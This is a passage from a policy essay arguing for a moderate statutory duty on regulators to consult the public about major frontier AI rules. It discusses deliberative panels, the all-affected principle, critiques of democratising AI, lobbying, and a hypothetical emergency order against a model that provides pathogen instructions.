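In the third case, people could still campaign for a change afterwards. That might be enough if the regulator could easily reverse the rule, but it would help much less if developers had already released models that a lower threshold would have covered.

Lafont argues that a deliberative panel can't stand in for everyone else, even though its members can study a technical draft properly. Unless the panel is unanimous, she says, other citizens have no more reason to think that its majority shares their values than that its minority does. She imagines a referendum in which people with no opinion follow the panel, which raises support for its recommendation from 65% to 80% and makes agreement look much wider than it is. She would rather use panels to inform public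 debate than to settle it.

The fourth premise therefore holds for important rules that officials make outside the legislature, when nobody else would see the text in time. That is enough for the moderate conclusion but not the strong one. The weak conclusion doesn't need the premise.

### Everyone a rule affects

Article 25 protects citizens, but frontier AI rules affect people in other countries too. A Kenyan nurse may depend on a model that American officials decided was safe. The US government could argue that it owes her no say because she isn't a citizen.

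Some political theorists would disagree. Under the all-affected principle, everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, illustrate the principle with a novel in which a billionaire in Texas cools the planet by firing sulphur into the atmosphere. Some countries get milder weather and others get worse storms, but people outside the United States have no democratic way to influence him. Releasing a dangerous AI model would raise the same problem.

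The political theorist Robert Goodin has the broadest answer. Fung and Gray report that he would give everyone in the world a vote, through representatives, on every decision that might affect them. In *Democratically Binding*, Goodin (2011) argues that an ideal democracy would need no limit on who has a vote but would need some limits on what people can vote about.

Robert Dahl thought the principle was probably the best available, but he also saw that it could have awkward results. A person might get a say over schools but not over zoning in the same city. People who paid more tax might claim more influence. A friend once told him, half seriously, that Latin Americans should be able to take part in US elections.

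Consultation avoids most of these difficulties because a comment isn't a vote. Fung and Gray count speaking in a public deliberation as influence, and they also count weaker arrangements in which officials only have to review how a decision affects outsiders. If an American regulator accepts comments from abroad, the nurse can point out a fault in its draft without diluting anyone's vote.

Lafont would separate justice, which requires fair rules for dealing with everyone we affect, from democracy, which requires that people subject to a rule can see themselves as its authors. This suggests that officials should read and answer comments from anyone but need to seek them only from people under their authority. An exception might be a rule that moves a risk abroad, for instance by banning a model at home but letting the developer export it.

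### The Right to AI, and the case against democratising it

Mushkani and colleagues want much more than consultation. They give four grounds for their Right to AI. The public should have input into decisions that affect it. AI systems can overlook minorities whose values are poorly represented in the training data. A few companies could come to shape what everyone knows and believes. And the public produced much of the training data.

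Mushkani and colleagues also adapt Arnstein's ladder into four tiers. In the lowest, people are consumers who can fill in a survey. In the second, companies take some feedback. In the third, governments regulate and may hold public consultations. In the highest, citizens have real authority, for example through assemblies that oversee audits. A duty to consult would secure only the third tier.

Their four grounds don't support that duty equally well. If the public has a claim because it produced the data, that claim would more naturally justify payment, or control over how companies use the data, than a comment period on tests for biological weapons. The claim about public input is more relevant, but it relies on something like the all-affected principle and has the same problem with scope.

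Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, opposes the whole idea of involving more people in more decisions about AI. He has five objections:

- It doesn't meet any real need for legitimacy.
- It duplicates existing forms of government.
- It takes a lot of resources, which leads to injustice.
- It is morally short-sighted and creates problems of its own.
- It is the wrong response to the injustices that prompted it.

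Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, answer some of these objections. On duplication, they reply that laws leave many important choices open. A law requiring watermarks on AI output, for example, doesn't settle whether companies may replace translators with AI. On resources, they suggest paying the most marginalised people to take part, since these people have the least time and money to do so. They would also record what participants say so that anyone can check what was done with it. *The urban right to AI* adds that the effort put into consultation should grow with the risk, and should be weighed against the consequences of a harmful or illegitimate system.

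Wielinga and Buijsman also think that being heard matters even when it changes nothing. They cite an experiment by Lee and colleagues in which people could discuss and alter an algorithm's division of goods within their group. 80% of the groups left the division unchanged, but being able to change it still made the process seem fairer to them. They may have valued having a say, or realised that there was no better division. They also had the power to change the result, unlike people who comment on a draft rule, so the experiment supports consultation only modestly.

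In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) treat eight common sceptical arguments as misconceptions, but accept that democratising AI may have drawbacks.

The two camps may be closer on consultation than on AI in general. Himmelreich wants to make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic, and requiring a regulator to publish its drafts and explain its decisions would arguably do that. His objections are convincing against involving the public in the design of every model and against a duty to consult on every minor rule. They are weaker against a moderate duty, unless the agency already has an equivalent one.

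### Lobbyists, experts and secrets

Consultation can favour organised interests. Business comments have often had more effect on US rules than comments from others, and a new duty to consult could give companies another chance to lobby. But if officials stopped consulting, companies would still get private meetings, and everyone else would lose the chance to see the draft. A public consultation at least lets opponents read and answer companies' written requests.

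A related worry is that officials will consult the public without letting the comments affect their decisions. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) examines official documents on a child welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a police camera programme in Detroit and surveillance oversight in Oakland. It concludes that agencies turn participation into meeting counts, coded feedback and compliance reports, which they can process without giving up any authority. Oakland was a partial exception. A badly designed duty to consult would produce more of these records and little else, so the duty has to cover what officials do with comments as well as how they collect them.

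Many of the questions are also technical. Few people can judge whether a given test would reliably catch models that could help someone make a biological weapon. But experts can't settle every question. Suppose developers submit 100 model versions, ten of which are dangerous, and a regulator has to choose between two pass marks.

| Invented figures | Dangerous versions caught | Safe versions wrongly blocked |
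|---|---|---|
| Lenient pass mark | 8 of 10 | 9 of 90 |
| Strict pass mark | 10 of 10 | 45 of 90 |

The strict pass mark catches two additional dangerous versions and blocks 36 additional safe ones. Experts can estimate these numbers, but they can't determine from their training whether catching the two is worth blocking the 36. Mushkani and colleagues propose that communities set the aims and limits in areas like this, while specialists set the technical parameters. An essay for Publix, a journalism centre in Berlin, similarly argues that collective decisions about AI need people's values as well as technical expertise.

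Lafont argues that a correct decision may not match your own values, and that you can make it your own only if you know the reasons for it. This is her answer to people who would leave the choice to experts because experts are more likely to be right. It is a good argument for publishing the table and asking people which row they would choose.

Secrecy and urgency usually affect when officials should consult and what they can publish. A regulator can describe a danger without explaining how to cause it, and it can act first and consult later. The main exceptions are negotiations with rival governments and the contents of classified tests. In those cases, officials may be able to satisfy only the weak conclusion, perhaps by consulting a committee of legislators with security clearance.

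### Rules that companies write

A developer can reply that its safety framework is a private document and that the right to participate is a right against the state. This reply is mostly correct in law but weaker morally. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) grades the legitimacy of AI governance on a four-point scale. An arrangement gets the lowest grade, "failing", if private actors exercise quasi-governmental authority without democratic authorisation or accountability to the people affected. The next grade up, "strained", includes delegation to bodies that aren't democratic.

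California's SB 53 probably belongs in the "strained" category, because it lets developers choose their own thresholds. The legislature's decision to allow this was a public act, so a government planning to do the same can consult on whether to leave the thresholds to companies. It can also require companies to consult on any part of a framework that the state relies on for public safety.

Some all-affected theorists would also apply their principle directly to companies. *Democratic AI is Possible. The Democracy Levels* (2024) offers milestones that companies as well as governments could use to make their AI decisions more democratic. But a legal duty covering every company policy would be excessive, since many of these policies matter only to staff and customers.

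### What a moderate duty would contain

A statute first has to define "major rule" so that officials can't escape the duty by relabelling a document. The definition could include any rule that determines which models the law covers, how much risk is acceptable before release, or what developers must tell outsiders about tests and incidents. It would also cover a voluntary accord signed by a minister. Minor corrections and decisions about a single company would be exempt, but the company would get its own hearing. If officials thought a borderline rule wasn't major, they would have to publish their reasons, and anyone could challenge them within 30 days.

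For bills, the duty would bind the minister who prepares the draft but not the legislature. Courts couldn't strike down the resulting statute because of a breach, which deals with Waldron's objection. But legislators would know that the minister had not consulted the public, and could refuse to continue with the bill until the minister did.

Sixty days is a reasonable minimum for comments. Canada's 30-day sprint was too short for many small organisations, while the US request on AI agents allowed 60. Officials would add time for major holidays. They would also have to consult while at least two options were still open, and publish the likely costs and risks of each. If the final text changed in a way nobody could have foreseen, they would hold a second round of perhaps three weeks, unless the change answered a published comment.

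Outreach is harder to write into law. In *Regulating AI without the people*, Ahmed Alrawi (2025) proposes requiring EU member states to hold local forums before they adopt national AI plans, and to make special efforts to reach low-income, migrant and rural people. He begins with Franciska Manuputty, a single mother in the Netherlands. Because of an algorithmic system, the tax authorities falsely accused her of benefits fraud and ordered her to repay €30,000. Someone with her experience could tell a regulator things about automated mistakes that a developer probably wouldn't notice.

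Holding national forums for every change to a compute threshold would be excessive. A lighter requirement would be for officials to list the groups most likely to suffer if the rule is wrong, contact their organisations directly and pay for their time. Officials would record in their published reply which organisations they contacted and which responded. For a risk that everyone shares, such as an engineered pandemic, they could also convene a deliberative panel on how much risk is acceptable and publish its advice before the comment period opens.

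In the reply, officials would address each substantive argument and give either the resulting change to the text or the reason for making none. They would also have to list their meetings with companies during the drafting and identify any resulting changes. Otherwise they could answer every public comment without disclosing the company meeting that decided the matter. Reporting how many meetings they had held or comments they had received would not satisfy the duty.

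Finally, there has to be a remedy. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* borrows three conditions for accountability (information, debate and judgment) and treats accountability as failing if either a competent forum or consequences are missing. A court can provide both. Anyone who had commented, or had lost the chance to, could sue within three months. Where constitutional rules on standing would exclude some of them, an ombudsman could at least investigate their complaints.

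Quashing a safety rule could put people in danger, so the court would normally leave it in force and give officials 90 days to carry out the step they had missed. It would quash the rule if they failed to do so, or if keeping it in force would do more harm than removing it. For a trivial mistake that made no difference, a declaration would be enough.

### An emergency order against a dangerous model

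Suppose that on March 1 a regulator discovers that a model already on sale gives reliable instructions for making a dangerous pathogen. The same day, the regulator orders the developer to stop offering the model.

Under a strong duty with no exceptions, the regulator would have to publish a draft and wait 60 days, until April 30, before it could act. During that time, anyone could keep asking the model for instructions, and people would learn from the draft that the model could provide them. Hardly anyone would defend that result. The weak duty would allow the order because legislators could question the minister and newspapers could discuss it, but the order could then stay in force for years without the regulator hearing from the people it harmed.

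Under a moderate duty, the order could take effect at once if the regulator signed a written finding explaining the danger and why the order couldn't wait. The developer would get a hearing within days. The regulator would then consult the public on a permanent rule for every model with the same capability.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| March 1 | The order takes effect |
| March 8 | The regulator publishes its reasons, without details that would help an attacker |
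| April 1 | It publishes a draft of the permanent rule |
| May 31 | The 60-day comment period ends |
| July 31 | It publishes its reply and the final rule |
| September 1 | The emergency order expires |

The comments could easily improve the rule. A vaccine laboratory might explain that the order had cut off a research tool, and request access for vetted scientists. Disabled people's organisations might ask for time to move accessibility apps to another model. A rival developer might show that the draft would also cover models that reliably refuse to give the instructions.

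None of them could check the regulator's central finding, because the regulator can't publish the prompts or the model's answers. An outside scientist with security clearance could repeat the tests and publish a short conclusion. This would be a poor substitute for public scrutiny, but better than relying on the regulator alone.

Because the order expires, the model could go back on sale on September 1 while still dangerous if officials fell behind. A court could therefore extend the order once, for 60 days, if the regulator showed that the danger remained. The regulator couldn't reissue the order under a new name without new evidence.

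The timetable wouldn't help much if the developer had let people download the model's weights, because an order on March 1 couldn't recall the copies. For models like this, a regulator would need to act before release, based on test results. It could consult months or years earlier on what evidence would justify such an order, how long the order could last and who should keep access. In the emergency, it would then only have to decide whether the model met criteria the public had already had a chance to challenge.
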